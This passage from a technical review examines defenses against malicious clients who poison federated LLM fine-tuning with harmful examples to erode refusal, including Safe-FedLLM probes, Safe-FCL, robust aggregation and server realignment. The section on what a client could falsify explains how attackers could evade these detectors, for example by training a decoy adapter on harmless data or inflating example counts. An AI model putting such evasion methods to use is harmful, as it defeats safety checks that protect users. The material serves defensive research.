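The honest client makes "cat" more likely and "dog" less likely, while the attacker does the reverse. Ye and colleagues say this contradiction makes such attacks easy to detect.

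Jebreel and colleagues' measurements show that the contradiction can be hard to see in a large model. They had one client train a network of about 11 million parameters twice, first on correct labels and then with one of the two animals relabeled as the other. The table gives the angle between the two resulting updates, depending on which parameters they compared:

| Parameters compared | Angle (degrees) |
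|---|---|
| Whole update | 0.41 |
| Output layer | 69 |
| Cat and dog outputs only | 115 |
| Other outputs | 18 |

The honest and malicious updates at the cat and dog outputs point in opposing directions, more than 90 degrees apart, but the whole updates are almost identical. Jebreel and colleagues explain that early layers learn general features, which the attack barely affects, and that many of a large network's parameters are redundant. In a network of only 22,000 parameters, however, whole updates were enough to separate the attackers.

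Successful defenses against label flipping tend to examine only selected parameters. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) proposes plotting clients' updates to the parameters connected to the attacked class's output, along the two directions in which those updates vary most.

This weakens Ye and colleagues' contrast. In a large model, comparing whole updates can miss attackers even when their goals contradict those of honest clients. Harmful examples are still harder to detect, because a language model has no single output for "refuse" and can begin a refusal with many different words. LoRA also spreads the change over many layers, so the server doesn't know in advance which parameters to examine.

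### The ten-client experiment

Ye and colleagues' direct evidence comes from an experiment with ten clients and five datasets, in which each dataset went to two clients. Six honest clients had data from LMSYS-Chat, WildChat or Dromedary-verbose (another instruction dataset), and four malicious clients had data from BeaverTails or MaliciousGen. At round 100, the last of the run, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of updates and saw no distinct clusters in a heat map of the results.

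The weights that Krum, DnC, FoolsGold and residual reweighting gave the ten clients show that none of the four rules identified all the attackers. Krum also gave two honest clients zero weight. The original Krum would have given nine clients zero weight, so this version must have kept several updates. A rule that dropped three or four of the ten clients at random would also exclude about two honest ones.

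The heat map is good evidence that grouping whole updates by direction would have failed in that round, but much weaker evidence for the shared-objective argument. Ten clients form 45 pairs, and only five of those pairs share a dataset. If the map had no clusters at all, the updates from two WildChat clients were no more similar to each other than to an update from a BeaverTails client. The comparison would then have missed every difference between the datasets, including harmless ones, and random noise would explain the result equally well.

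The overall level of similarity could help separate these explanations, because a strong shared objective should make all the updates similar and noise should make them all dissimilar. But Ye and colleagues discuss only the absence of clusters.

The choice of round also matters. The learning rate falls during training, so the updates at round 100 were among the smallest and changed the model little. By then the model had probably also learned much of what the attackers were trying to teach it. Tao and colleagues found that updates drift as training continues, and that their trained classifier's precision declined steadily in later rounds. A heat map from round 5, when catching the attackers would have prevented more damage, might have looked different.

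Malicious updates do cluster in some other settings. *STAR-FL* (2026) reports that in attacks with hidden triggers, poisoned updates were more similar to one another than honest updates were. But it compared only updates to the model's final layer, and the attackers were all teaching the same triggered behavior, which is a narrower goal than answering harmful requests of every kind.

### From similar objectives to similar updates

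Similar objectives don't guarantee similar updates, because an update depends on the requests as well as the answers. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error at its output. The cosine similarity between two such gradients is

cos(δ₁, δ₂) × cos(x₁, x₂)

Suppose two clients each teach the model to begin an answer with the same word, but in response to different requests. Their errors might have a similarity of 0.9 and their inputs a similarity of only 0.3, which gives the gradients a similarity of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. These figures are invented, and a real update combines thousands of such gradients, but the example shows how a shared goal can produce quite different changes. In label flipping, the inputs are alike but the errors conflict, as in the cat example, where the two columns of errors have a cosine similarity of −0.90.

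Language models represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones, even before safety training, so harmful examples should leave some recognizable pattern in an update. Whether that pattern stands out depends on how large it is compared with everything else that varies between clients.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared harmful and harmless updates outside federated learning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 unsafe pairs from BeaverTails. They found the main directions of change in each update, then measured the overlap between two sets of directions on a scale from 0 (the sets are at right angles) to 1 (they span the same space).

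The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped more than chance would predict. In chat models, they generally overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update, the change that turns a pre-trained model into a chat model. In models that Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned themselves, the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety-tuning update. They conclude that all these kinds of training use general learning directions, in which a change has a large effect whatever the model is learning.

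This supports Ye and colleagues' claim only in part. The overlap measure ignores sign, so an update and its opposite would score 1. Two updates can use the same directions and still change the model differently. Mathematics was also the only harmless subject in the comparison, so the results don't show whether a harmful update would stand out more than, for example, a medical one.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tried to remove the harmful part of an update from a model trained on mathematics mixed with harmful examples. Removing the main alignment directions lowered both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy, which is a setback for methods that try to clean an update. Identifying which client sent a harmful update is easier, however, because the server doesn't have to separate the harmful part from the useful part.

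### Differences among honest clients

In Li and colleagues' experiments, DnC and ClippedClustering blocked the attackers when every honest client had medical questions but failed when half had mathematics problems instead. Shared objectives alone can't explain this difference, because the harmful updates must have looked different from the honest ones in the medical run. The attackers trained on the same kind of data in both runs, but the honest clients were more varied in the second.

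A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose that training on medicine, mathematics or harmful requests moves the model 10 units, each in its own direction, with the three directions at right angles and no noise. Three of 15 clients are malicious:

| Honest clients | Honest client's distance from the average | Attacker's distance from the average | Honest client's DnC score | Attacker's DnC score |
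|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 medical | 2.8 | 11.3 | 8 | 128 |
| 6 medical, 6 mathematics | 7.5 | 9.8 | 50 | 0 |

With medical clients only, the attackers are four times as far from the average as honest clients, but in the mixed group they are only 1.3 times as far. DnC does even worse because the updates now vary most along the direction between medicine and mathematics. The attackers are exactly average in that direction, so DnC removes honest clients and keeps the attackers.

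Jebreel and colleagues saw a similar effect with images. When clients held different proportions of each class, honest and malicious updates became harder to separate, even in the small network. In an extreme case where each client had images of only one digit, the updates clustered by digit. Updates from four attackers who had relabeled their sevens as ones formed a cluster very close to the updates from honest clients who held ones. Dividing such updates into two groups, as ClippedClustering does, would reveal little about which clients were malicious.

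Diversity doesn't explain the failures in Li and colleagues' single-subject runs, such as DnC's failure with mathematics problems. That one might be due to the form of the answers, since the mathematics data contain step-by-step solutions, which are closer to the detailed answers that attackers use than the medical data's multiple-choice questions are. If the form matters, the shared-objective argument would apply better to mathematics than to medicine. This is speculative, because ClippedClustering worked with both subjects and Li and colleagues did not vary the form of the answers separately.

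Diversity also explains little about Ye and colleagues' main experiments, because all the honest clients drew their examples from a single dataset. Sampling only three clients per round is a more likely cause there. Their heat map included three honest datasets, so we can't use it to separate the effect of diversity from that of a shared objective.

Harmful updates may also look normal because many clients send them. Zhao and colleagues studied hidden triggers in a setting where some clients had unknowingly collected poisoned examples. With 10% of each affected client's data poisoned, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time when one client in ten was affected, but more than 60% of the time when four in ten were. Krum kept the trigger's success rate near zero while affected clients were in the minority. It failed once they became the majority, because the clean updates were then the unusual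 ones.

Krum's success in the first case fits the diversity explanation, since all the clients drew on the same kind of data and a small difference could stand out. The failure matters when honest clients have harmful examples in their data that they haven't noticed. If every client's chat logs contain a few such examples, comparing the clients' updates won't single out any of them.

### Why a normal-looking update can still be recognizable

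Overall comparisons can miss a difference that is obvious in one direction. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each update has 10,000 parameters and that honest updates differ only by random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter. The typical distance between two honest updates is

√(2 × 10,000) ≈ 141.4

Now suppose that training on harmful examples adds a shift of 10 along one direction. The typical distance between an honest and a harmful update becomes

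√(2 × 10,000 + 10²) ≈ 141.8

Distances between honest updates already vary by about 1, so this increase is too small to notice. But along the shifted direction, the harmful update is ten standard deviations from the average honest update. A server given this direction could set a threshold halfway between them and would misclassify fewer than one update in a million. The shift is hard to detect from distance because distance also includes noise from thousands of irrelevant directions.

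The server has to find the harmful direction. DnC looks for the direction of greatest variation, but this would not work with ten updates of this kind. Noise alone would give them a variance of about 1,000 in some directions, while three shifted updates would add only about 21 in the harmful direction.

Labeled examples make the search much easier because the server can estimate the harmful direction by subtracting the average of known honest updates from the average of known harmful ones. With one update of each kind, the noise in this estimate is 14 times as large as the shift. With 100 of each, the estimated direction separates new honest and harmful updates by 5.8 standard deviations, and with 1,000 of each, by 9.1.

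Real updates are more complicated, because honest clients also differ systematically and noise can be correlated across parameters. Some real shifts must also be larger than this one, or DnC could not have detected the attackers among the medical clients.

Ye and colleagues' argument applies to comparisons made without labels, especially those that treat all parameters alike, but not to every test. Tao and colleagues found that a classifier trained on labeled updates can separate harmful updates from honest ones. Attackers may then shape their updates to pass whatever check the server uses.

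Examining fewer parameters can also reduce the noise. *FedLNS* (2026) warns that ordinary variation among honest clients can hide malicious changes in a large update, and proposes a test based on the normalization layers. If the clients fall into two groups, the server keeps the group that deviates less. This does not require knowing how many clients are malicious.

Knowing how honest updates are structured can sometimes replace labels. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (He, Chen and Feng, 2026) assumes that honest clients' LoRA changes share a small set of input directions. Its method subtracts the clients' adapted weights from one another in pairs to cancel the common base model, then estimates the shared directions from the differences. It accepts a client if that client's differences from most other clients lie almost entirely within those directions.

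He and colleagues prove that this identifies the honest clients if they form a majority and the other clients' changes lie clearly outside the shared directions. Their experiment used a text-copying task, not refusal. Harmful examples might not meet the second condition, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless training change a model along overlapping directions.

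## Detectors trained to recognize harmful updates

A server can train a classifier to tell harmful updates from honest ones, so it doesn't need the harmful ones to be outliers. It can get labeled examples by simulating a federation in advance and recording how each kind of training changes the model. Tao and colleagues took this approach in Safe-FedLLM, which they released in January 2026 and published at the ACL conference that year. In their simulations, the best version restored refusal almost completely in most settings. However, that version relies on a measurement that clients make themselves, and no version works as designed if the server can't see individual updates.

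### How Safe-FedLLM scores an update

The detector, which Tao and colleagues call a probe, takes four steps to build:

1. Simulate ten rounds of federated training in which half of the clients are malicious, and label each client's updates as honest or malicious.
2. After each local training step t, calculate how far the adapter's B matrices have moved since local training began, ΔB = Bₜ − B₀. Keep only the B matrices in the model's first layer.
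3. String these numbers together into one vector, x, and divide it by its length to get x̃ = x / ‖x‖.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number (together, the vector a) and a constant c.

The probe then gives any new update a probability of being malicious:

s = σ(a · x̃ + c)

As before, σ gives a value between 0 and 1. The probe stays fixed during federated training and flags an update if s is at least 0.8. Step 3 removes the size of the change and keeps only its direction, so a client can't escape detection by shrinking its update.

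The probe uses very little of each update. Llama3.1-8B's adapter had 3.41 million trainable parameters, which matches LoRA applied to two attention matrices in each of its 32 layers. If so, the first layer's B matrices contain about 41,000 numbers, or 1.2% of the adapter.

Tao and colleagues chose this approach after plotting the first-layer B updates from honest and malicious clients, which formed separate groups for both Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The plots alone are weak evidence because they use linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labeled groups. With thousands of parameters and few updates, it can separate the groups even when the differences are only noise. The probe's success on new updates is much better evidence that the difference is real, even though Ye and colleagues saw no clusters when they compared whole updates.

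### From scores to aggregation weights

Safe-FedLLM converts the probe's output into a security factor wᵢ for each client, from 0 (distrusted) to 1 (trusted). The server then multiplies each client's usual FedAvg weight by this factor:

client i's share = nᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼwⱼ

Suppose three clients have equal amounts of data and security factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. The factors add up to 1.75, so the clients' shares are 51%, 46% and 3%. But if all three have factors of 0.05, each client's share is a third, the same as if all three had factors of 0.9. The server therefore keeps the previous global model when the average factor is below 0.2.

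One trusted client among three is usually enough to keep the average above that threshold. With three attackers among ten clients, the server would generally skip only the one draw in 120 that contains all three. When a draw contains two attackers and one honest client, the honest client supplies most of the combined update, which would not happen under rules that follow the majority.

The three variants calculate the security factor differently.

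In the **step variant**, the probe checks the client's update after each of its ten local training steps. The client's factor is the share of checks that found nothing suspicious, with older rounds counting slightly less. If the probe flags nine of ten steps in a client's first round, the factor is 0.1. If it flags all ten the next time, the factor becomes 0.95 / (0.95 + 18.55), or about 0.05.

**Client variant.** The probe checks only the final update. A calibration function g turns its probability into a penalty, and the factor is 1 − g(s), averaged over the rounds the client has joined:

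g(s) = ½σ(10(s − 0.4)) if s ≤ 0.8, and ½[1 + σ(10(s − 0.9))] if s > 0.8

Even when the probe assigns probability 1 to a client being malicious, g(1) is only 0.87, so the client's weight is multiplied by 0.13. In a round with two such clients and one clearly honest one, the attackers still supply about 21% of the combined update. Averaged over all possible draws with three attackers among ten clients, they supply about 7%, compared with 30% under FedAvg.

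In the shadow variant, each client trains a second adapter on its data. The probe examines this shadow adapter, which never enters the global model. If the probe flags a share ρ of the shadow adapter's training steps, the factor is (1 − ρ)⁷. Flagging one step in ten reduces the factor to 0.48, and flagging five in ten reduces it to 0.008.

### Results under attack

The main tests used the same set-up as Tao and colleagues' comparison of older rules, with three of the ten clients malicious. The table gives MD-Judge safety rates in percent. Each row names the honest clients' data first.

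| Model and data | FedAvg, no attack | FedAvg | Step | Client | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1, LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 75.77 | 14.81 | 76.35 | 65.96 | 77.12 |
| Llama3.1, LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 75.77 | 12.31 | 74.42 | 78.08 | 79.04 |
| Llama3.1, WildChat, BeaverTails | 53.85 | 7.88 | 52.50 | 54.81 | 51.35 |
| Llama3.1, WildChat, MaliciousGen | 52.69 | 5.77 | 52.50 | 55.77 | 51.35 |
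| Qwen2.5, LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 96.15 | 44.23 | 58.46 | 56.73 | 96.92 |
| Qwen2.5, LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 96.73 | 31.35 | 92.12 | 73.27 | 96.35 |
| Qwen2.5, WildChat, BeaverTails | 95.00 | 37.69 | 72.12 | 75.77 | 95.96 |
| Qwen2.5, WildChat, MaliciousGen | 95.77 | 26.35 | 95.38 | 95.77 | 96.35 |

In all eight settings, the shadow variant's score was either higher than the score without an attack or within 3 points of it. Its small leads are probably noise. The lead in the first row amounts to seven of AdvBench's 520 requests.

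The other two variants were less reliable on Qwen2.5-7B, where they recovered only about a quarter of the loss with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails. Tao and colleagues report detection rates only for Llama3.1-8B, so it isn't clear whether the probe missed the attackers on Qwen or the weighting left them too much influence.

The published percentages for Llama correspond to the 60 updates that clients send in 20 rounds. In the table's first setting, the client variant caught all 20 malicious updates and wrongly flagged 3 of the 40 honest ones. The shadow variant flagged every malicious training step and no honest ones. Across all dataset combinations and attacker ratios tested, it caught at least 99% of malicious steps and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones.

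It also withstood larger numbers of attackers, but less evenly than the main text of the paper suggests. The next table gives its MD-Judge scores for Llama3.1-8B:

| Honest and malicious data | No attack, FedAvg | 2 of 10 malicious | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 75.77 | 77.31 | 77.12 | 75.00 | 75.38 |
| LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 75.77 | 74.42 | 79.04 | 75.00 | 74.04 |
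| WildChat, BeaverTails | 53.85 | 46.92 | 51.35 | 50.96 | 41.54 |
| WildChat, MaliciousGen | 52.69 | 47.88 | 51.35 | 47.88 | 36.73 |

With five attackers, the WildChat scores were 12 and 16 points below the score without an attack, but still far above FedAvg's 5.00 and 4.42. Missed attackers probably explain little of the drop, since the probe still caught more than 99% of malicious steps. A shortage of refusal examples, which a detector can't supply, is a more likely cause, because the server excludes half of the clients and this model learned less refusal from WildChat to begin with.

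General helpfulness stayed close to FedAvg's in most runs. The exception was the step variant when Llama3.1-8B trained on WildChat with BeaverTails attackers. It scored 3.02 on MT-1, compared with 3.95 for FedAvg and 4.10 for the shadow variant. It scored similarly low at the other three attacker ratios with these datasets, so the drop was probably not due to chance.

Each variant lengthened federated training by 3.2%, from 2 hours 35 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. For the shadow variant, this assumes that clients train both adapters in parallel, which doubled GPU memory use from 20.62 to 41.24 gigabytes. A hospital might be able to provide that much memory, but a phone could not.

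### What the probe depends on

A probe works only if new updates resemble the ones it was trained on, so Tao and colleagues require clients' adapters to start from the same random seed as the simulation. In LoRA, the gradient for B depends on A because it is proportional to GAᵀ, where G is the gradient that the full weight matrix would receive.

For example, suppose one row of G is (5, −2) and the adapter has rank 1. If A = (1, 0), the matching entry in B gets a gradient proportional to 5. If A = (0, 1), the gradient is proportional to −2. The same training example pushes that entry in opposite directions depending on A, so a probe trained with one A can't classify updates made with the other.

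Tao and colleagues warn that a shared seed may be hard to guarantee in practice. A server could easily arrange one if it trains the probe and sends out the first adapter, but not if the federation has already begun training or the probe comes from someone else. Each base model also needs its own probe, because different models produce different patterns of updates even from identical data.

The step and client variants also become less precise in later rounds, as the learning rate falls and updates drift. Changes in A probably contribute, for the same reason that the seed matters. Tao and colleagues deal with this by freezing each client's security factor after round 20. An attacker could therefore train on harmless data for 20 rounds, then on harmful data for the next 80, and keep its good rating.

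Fixing the factors early also suits only small federations. When the server draws three of ten clients per round, nearly every client takes part at least once in 20 rounds. With 100 clients, 54% would never be drawn in that time, so the server would have no score to fix for them. The shadow variant avoids both problems. Its second adapter stays separate from the global model and trains at a constant learning rate, so the probe can keep scoring clients throughout training.

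Tao and colleagues kept the examples used in the attacks out of the probe's training data, but they drew both sets from the same four datasets. The probe may have learned partly to tell chat logs from other text by their length, format or style.

They report no test of the probe on datasets absent from its training data. One informative test would give honest clients the pairs in BeaverTails that people labelled as safe. If the probe flagged those clients, it would be detecting the dataset rather than harmful content. Another test would include a small share of harmful examples in honest clients' data without their noticing, since every client in the experiments was either fully honest or fully malicious.

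### Adapting the detector to new tasks

Ma, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) came closest to an independent test in *Safe-FCL*, which studies federations that train on one task after another. They sorted nearly 50,000 question-and-answer pairs from 34 public sources into five subjects, such as digital security and privacy. Malicious clients had harmful examples, while honest clients had neutral and refusal examples. Ten clients, three of them malicious, trained Llama-3.1-8B on four of the subjects for 100 rounds each. The fifth subject, discrimination and interpersonal harm, tested whether the detectors worked on a kind of harm absent from their training.

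Safe-FCL, their method, continues to train its detector as the subjects change. At the start of each subject, it collects labeled updates from honest and malicious training and adjusts the detector to them. To keep the detector from forgetting earlier subjects, it removes any change along directions that mattered for them:

new weights = old weights + D − (DU)Uᵀ

D is the proposed change, and the columns of U are the protected directions. If D is (3, 4) and the first direction is protected, removing the protected component leaves (0, 4). The detector then stays fixed for that subject's 100 rounds. It scores clients on separate training runs, much as the shadow variant does. Safe-FCL also skips rounds in which the average score is too low.

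Safe-FCL also weights each part of the adapter separately. It compares the size and direction of a client's change in each part with past updates, and combines the deviation D with the client's safety score s:

retained share = exp[−λ(1 − s)D]

The constant λ sets how strict the rule is. The rule shrinks an unusual change from a suspicious client but leaves the same change intact if it comes from a trusted one.

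The table shows average MD-Judge scores on all the subjects learned so far:

| Method | After subject 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 41.26 | 59.44 | 42.89 | 52.62 |
| Safe-FedLLM, step | 85.31 | 93.48 | 53.14 | 93.65 |
| Safe-FedLLM, client | 57.58 | 71.68 | 47.48 | 74.94 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow | 48.25 | 95.11 | 83.37 | 95.34 |
| Safe-FCL | 92.31 | 96.62 | 87.57 | 95.98 |

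Safe-FCL led at every stage, although by only 0.64 points at the end, and its main advantage was consistency. The shadow variant, which had been nearly perfect in Tao and colleagues' own tests, hardly improved on FedAvg after the first subject, physical and public safety. Its detector classified only 75% of updates correctly on that subject. When Ma and colleagues swapped the first and last subjects, so that digital security came first, the detector's accuracy on the first subject was 99.6%. A probe's accuracy evidently depends on the subject of the clients' data.

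Detection accuracy was generally high on the held-out subject, but it varied with the order of training:

| Detector | Four subjects, first order (%) | Held-out subject, first order (%) | Four subjects, second order (%) | Held-out subject, second order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-FedLLM, step | 87.04 | 90.33 | 79.62 | 93.00 |
| Safe-FedLLM, client | 92.50 | 91.67 | 86.25 | 88.33 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow | 92.25 | 77.17 | 91.59 | 94.40 |
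| Safe-FCL without protection against forgetting | 92.39 | 96.30 | 99.36 | 89.93 |
| Safe-FCL | 94.51 | 96.60 | 99.64 | 95.87 |

These results make it less likely that detectors recognize only the style of particular datasets, but they don't rule it out, because the held-out subject came from the same collection of sources. Accuracy can also make a detector look better than it is. If 70% of the test updates were honest, as 70% of the clients were, a detector that called every update honest would be 70% accurate, not far below the shadow variant's 77%.

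Safe-FCL only partly solves the drift problem. It can handle a change of subject if someone knows the change is coming and can supply labeled malicious updates for it, but it has no mechanism for detecting a new kind of attack in the middle of a subject. Protection against forgetting added only 2.1 points to average accuracy in the first order and 0.3 in the second. Even with this protection, accuracy on earlier subjects fell by 6.5 points in the first order, compared with about 1 point for the shadow variant.

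Ma and colleagues don't report a run without attackers, so their scores don't show how much of the attackers' damage Safe-FCL prevented. They also don't measure helpfulness, although their honest clients trained on many refusal examples, which could have made the model refuse harmless requests.

### What a client could falsify

Both detectors assume that a malicious client trains on harmful data but otherwise follows instructions. Several of the quantities they depend on come from the client, which could falsify them:

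| Quantity | Used by | What a dishonest client could do |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples, n | All versions | Overstate it |
| Final update | Client variant | Alter it before sending |
| Updates after each local step | Step variant | Invent harmless earlier steps |
| Shadow adapter or separate training run | Shadow variant, Safe-FCL | Train it on harmless data |

A malicious client can overstate n to regain much of the influence the detector took away. For example, if a malicious client has a security factor of 0.05, two honest clients have factors of 0.9, and each of the three has 500 examples, the malicious client's share of the total weight is 3%. If it claims to have 10,000 examples, its share rises to 36%. The server could limit this by capping n or by giving every client the same weight.

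The shadow variant has the best results but is also the easiest to deceive. The client trains one adapter for the probe and another for the global model, and the method doesn't check that both were trained on the same data. A malicious client could train the first on harmless conversations and the second on harmful examples. Even a perfectly accurate probe would then give the client a high security factor.

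Safe-FCL scores clients in a similar way, so the same trick should work on it. It also compares the client's real update with past updates, but if the client has a perfect safety score (s = 1), the update passes in full however much it deviates, because 1 − s is zero.

The client variant is harder to evade, since the server can apply the probe to the update it receives. An attacker could still manipulate that update. The probe uses only the first layer, so a client might combine a first layer from harmless training with the other 31 from harmful training. It is unknown whether the combined update would still weaken refusal. Tao and colleagues didn't test attackers who know about the probe, and Ma and colleagues list adaptive and coordinated attacks as unexplored.

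### When the server can't see the updates

Even the client variant needs access to each client's update, which many federations would prefer to hide. Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, explain that updates can reveal private data and that attackers have reconstructed training examples from them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SecLoRA*, warn that LoRA's adapter matrices can also leak sensitive data.

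Secure aggregation protects the updates by letting the server learn only their sum. In one version, each client splits every number in its update into random-looking shares and sends them to separate helpers. The example below uses two helpers and keeps only the last two digits of each sum:

| | Private value | Share for helper 1 | Share for helper 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 7 | 45 | 62 |
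| Client B | 12 | 90 | 22 |
| Client C | 5 | 31 | 74 |
| Sum | 24 | 66 | 58 |

Neither helper alone can work out any client's value. Their totals add up to 124, and the last two digits give the correct sum, 24. The server can use this sum to update the global model, but it has no individual updates for a probe to examine. The older robust aggregation rules have the same problem, since they also compare individual updates. So does *FedLNS*, which tries to do without labeled attacks and a trained detector.

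Cryptography can restore some checks. A client can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its update meets a condition but doesn't reveal the update. But according to Choi and colleagues, such systems mostly support simple conditions, such as a limit on the update's length. A client that trains normally on harmful examples would probably pass these checks.

In Choi and colleagues' own system, the helpers jointly run more complex checks on the hidden updates, such as measuring how accurate one client's model is on another client's data. They tested it against attacks that reduce accuracy. Harmful examples barely affect general helpfulness, so the check would instead need to measure whether the model refuses harmful requests. The system also requires most helpers to be honest and assumes that only a small share of clients, such as 10%, is corrupt.

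A Safe-FedLLM probe might suit this kind of computation because its main operation is a weighted sum, which helpers can easily calculate from shares. Normalizing the update, comparing the score with a threshold and applying a hidden weight would take more work. Mai, Yan and Pang show that a related approach is possible with RFLPA, which measures how similar clients' updates are to one from the server under secure aggregation. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested their detectors this way.

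*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes FedGT, a system that uses group testing to identify malicious clients under secure aggregation. Group testing generally involves testing combined results from overlapping groups of clients and working out which members could explain the suspicious results. Larger groups hide each client better but also dilute a harmful update.

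In *INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026), clients reveal which adapter parameters changed most, but not by how much. The server compares these lists, excludes groups of clients that look suspicious and runs secure aggregation on the rest. The method separated honest clients from those planting hidden triggers, mainly when the attackers shared a trigger. Attackers who train on many kinds of harmful request may have less in common. The basic version assumes that clients report their lists honestly, but the paper examines false reports as an extension and suggests protected reporting for stricter deployments.

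## Realigning the model on the server

A server that has no access to individual updates, or can't identify the harmful ones, can still train the combined model to refuse harmful requests again after the clients have finished. Researchers call this realignment. Ye and colleagues proposed it as their remedy for malicious clients, and it doesn't require identifying the attackers or establishing that there were any.

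After the last of the 100 rounds, the server trains the combined LoRA adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some are refusal examples, and the rest are neutral examples to keep the model helpful. If the server used the clients' batch size of 16, it would go through the set eight times. The extra computation is modest compared with the 3,000 steps the clients take together during federated training.

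### Where the examples come from

The clients' data stay private, so the server has to find its 1,000 examples elsewhere. Ye and colleagues compared three sources: an existing dataset, another language model (Mistral) and the damaged model itself. From a dataset, the server simply samples examples of both kinds. With either model, it generates them as follows:

1. The server asks the model for ten questions that a malicious user might ask to get dangerous information, and repeats this until it has enough.
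2. It gives each question back to the model with a note that the question is dangerous, and asks for a safe response.
3. It pairs that response with the original question, leaving out the note.
4. For the neutral examples, it asks for practical everyday questions and records the model's ordinary answers.

One generated question asks how to hack into someone's phone, and the response starts by pointing out that this is illegal. The note in step 2, which tells the model that a question is dangerous, matters most when the damaged model writes its own examples, because it would often comply without the note. Training on harmful examples changed the model's default behavior, but the model can evidently still decline with the note in its prompt. Realignment then trains it to give the same response without the note.

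### Results by source

The table gives the results for Llama2-7B with three malicious clients among ten. Each cell has the MD-Judge safety rate in percent, followed by the MT-1 helpfulness score.

| Honest and malicious data | No attack | Attack, no repair | Existing dataset | Another model | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 66.15 / 4.19 | 25.96 / 4.14 | 44.23 / 4.11 | 84.23 / 4.23 | 72.88 / 3.73 |
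| LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 66.15 / 4.19 | 11.35 / 4.19 | 34.32 / 4.19 | 83.08 / 4.18 | 72.69 / 3.89 |
| WildChat, BeaverTails | 43.27 / 4.75 | 12.31 / 4.54 | 17.50 / 4.85 | 82.12 / 4.33 | 57.69 / 4.39 |
| WildChat, MaliciousGen | 43.27 / 4.75 | 5.78 / 4.40 | 13.27 / 4.61 | 72.50 / 4.13 | 62.12 / 4.33 |

Examples generated by another model gave the highest safety rate in every setting. The existing dataset undid less than half of the damage with LMSYS-Chat and no more than a fifth with WildChat. Both kinds of generated data raised the safety rate above what it was without an attack. This was possible because Llama2-7B had learned refusal only from the clients' chat logs, so the server was giving it new safety training as well as repairing the damage.

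Ye and colleagues conclude that realignment improves safety without a significant loss of helpfulness. The LMSYS-Chat runs with examples from another model support this, but helpfulness fell in other runs. Examples from the damaged model lowered MT-1 from 4.14 to 3.73 in the first setting, and examples from another model lowered it by 0.2 to 0.3 in the WildChat runs.

Shorter training may avoid some of this loss of helpfulness. When Ye and colleagues varied the length of training on the damaged model's own examples, 400 steps gave a better MT-1 score than 500 in all four settings. Shorter training still improved safety over no repair. With WildChat and BeaverTails, the lowest MD-Judge score at any length was 41.73, compared with 12.31 without repair. However, they found the best length by comparing benchmark scores, so a server would need its own test of helpfulness to determine when to stop.

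Realignment with another model's examples was also much less sensitive to the number of attackers than the robust aggregation rules were. With one to four malicious clients out of ten, Rule scores were between 74 and 82. In the larger federations, where 30% of clients were malicious, realignment raised MD-Judge scores from 11.35 to 80.77 with 50 clients and from 9.42 to 82.12 with 100. On Mistral-7B, it raised the Rule score from 45.77 to 89.04, almost the same as without an attack, while MT-1 fell from 5.15 to 5.04.

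### Coding data, robust rules and runs without attackers

Realignment could erase the specialist skills that clients joined the federation to gain. Ye and colleagues tested this with honest clients whose data was half programming exercises and half LMSYS-Chat, and measured programming skill on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems.

| Model | Rule (%) | MD-Judge (%) | MT-1 | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
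| No attack | 60.00 | 42.12 | 4.08 | 17.07 |
| Attack, no repair | 35.19 | 7.50 | 3.86 | 14.63 |
| Existing dataset | 55.96 | 25.77 | 4.50 | 15.24 |
| Another model | 76.73 | 87.88 | 4.11 | 17.68 |

The model realigned with another model's examples solved 29 problems, one more than the model trained without attackers. So realignment didn't erase its coding ability, but this is a weak test because Llama2-7B could solve few problems to begin with.

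The server can also combine realignment with a robust aggregation rule. Ye and colleagues tried this with LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails and another model's examples. After realignment, the six rules scored between 82.31 and 88.08 on MD-Judge, compared with 84.23 for plain FedAvg. Krum scored highest before realignment and lowest afterwards. Differences this small could be noise, so the choice of rule seems to matter little if the server realigns the model.

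Realignment needs only the combined model, so it should also work with secure aggregation, an important advantage over detectors and robust aggregation rules.

Ye and colleagues also realigned a model that ten honest clients had trained on WildChat:

| Source of examples | Rule (%) | MD-Judge (%) | MT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No realignment | 79.04 | 43.27 | 4.75 |
| Existing dataset | 76.35 | 41.35 | 4.89 |
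| Another model | 82.31 | 74.62 | 4.24 |
| The model itself | 88.08 | 69.62 | 4.65 |

Realigning on the existing dataset didn't improve safety, and the slightly lower safety scores are probably noise. Realigning on examples the model generated itself raised the MD-Judge score by 26 points and lowered MT-1 only slightly. Realignment can therefore help when honest clients' data don't train the model to refuse enough. These runs don't test whether it restores refusals eroded by training on neutral data, because the starting model didn't refuse to begin with.

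### Why the source matters so much

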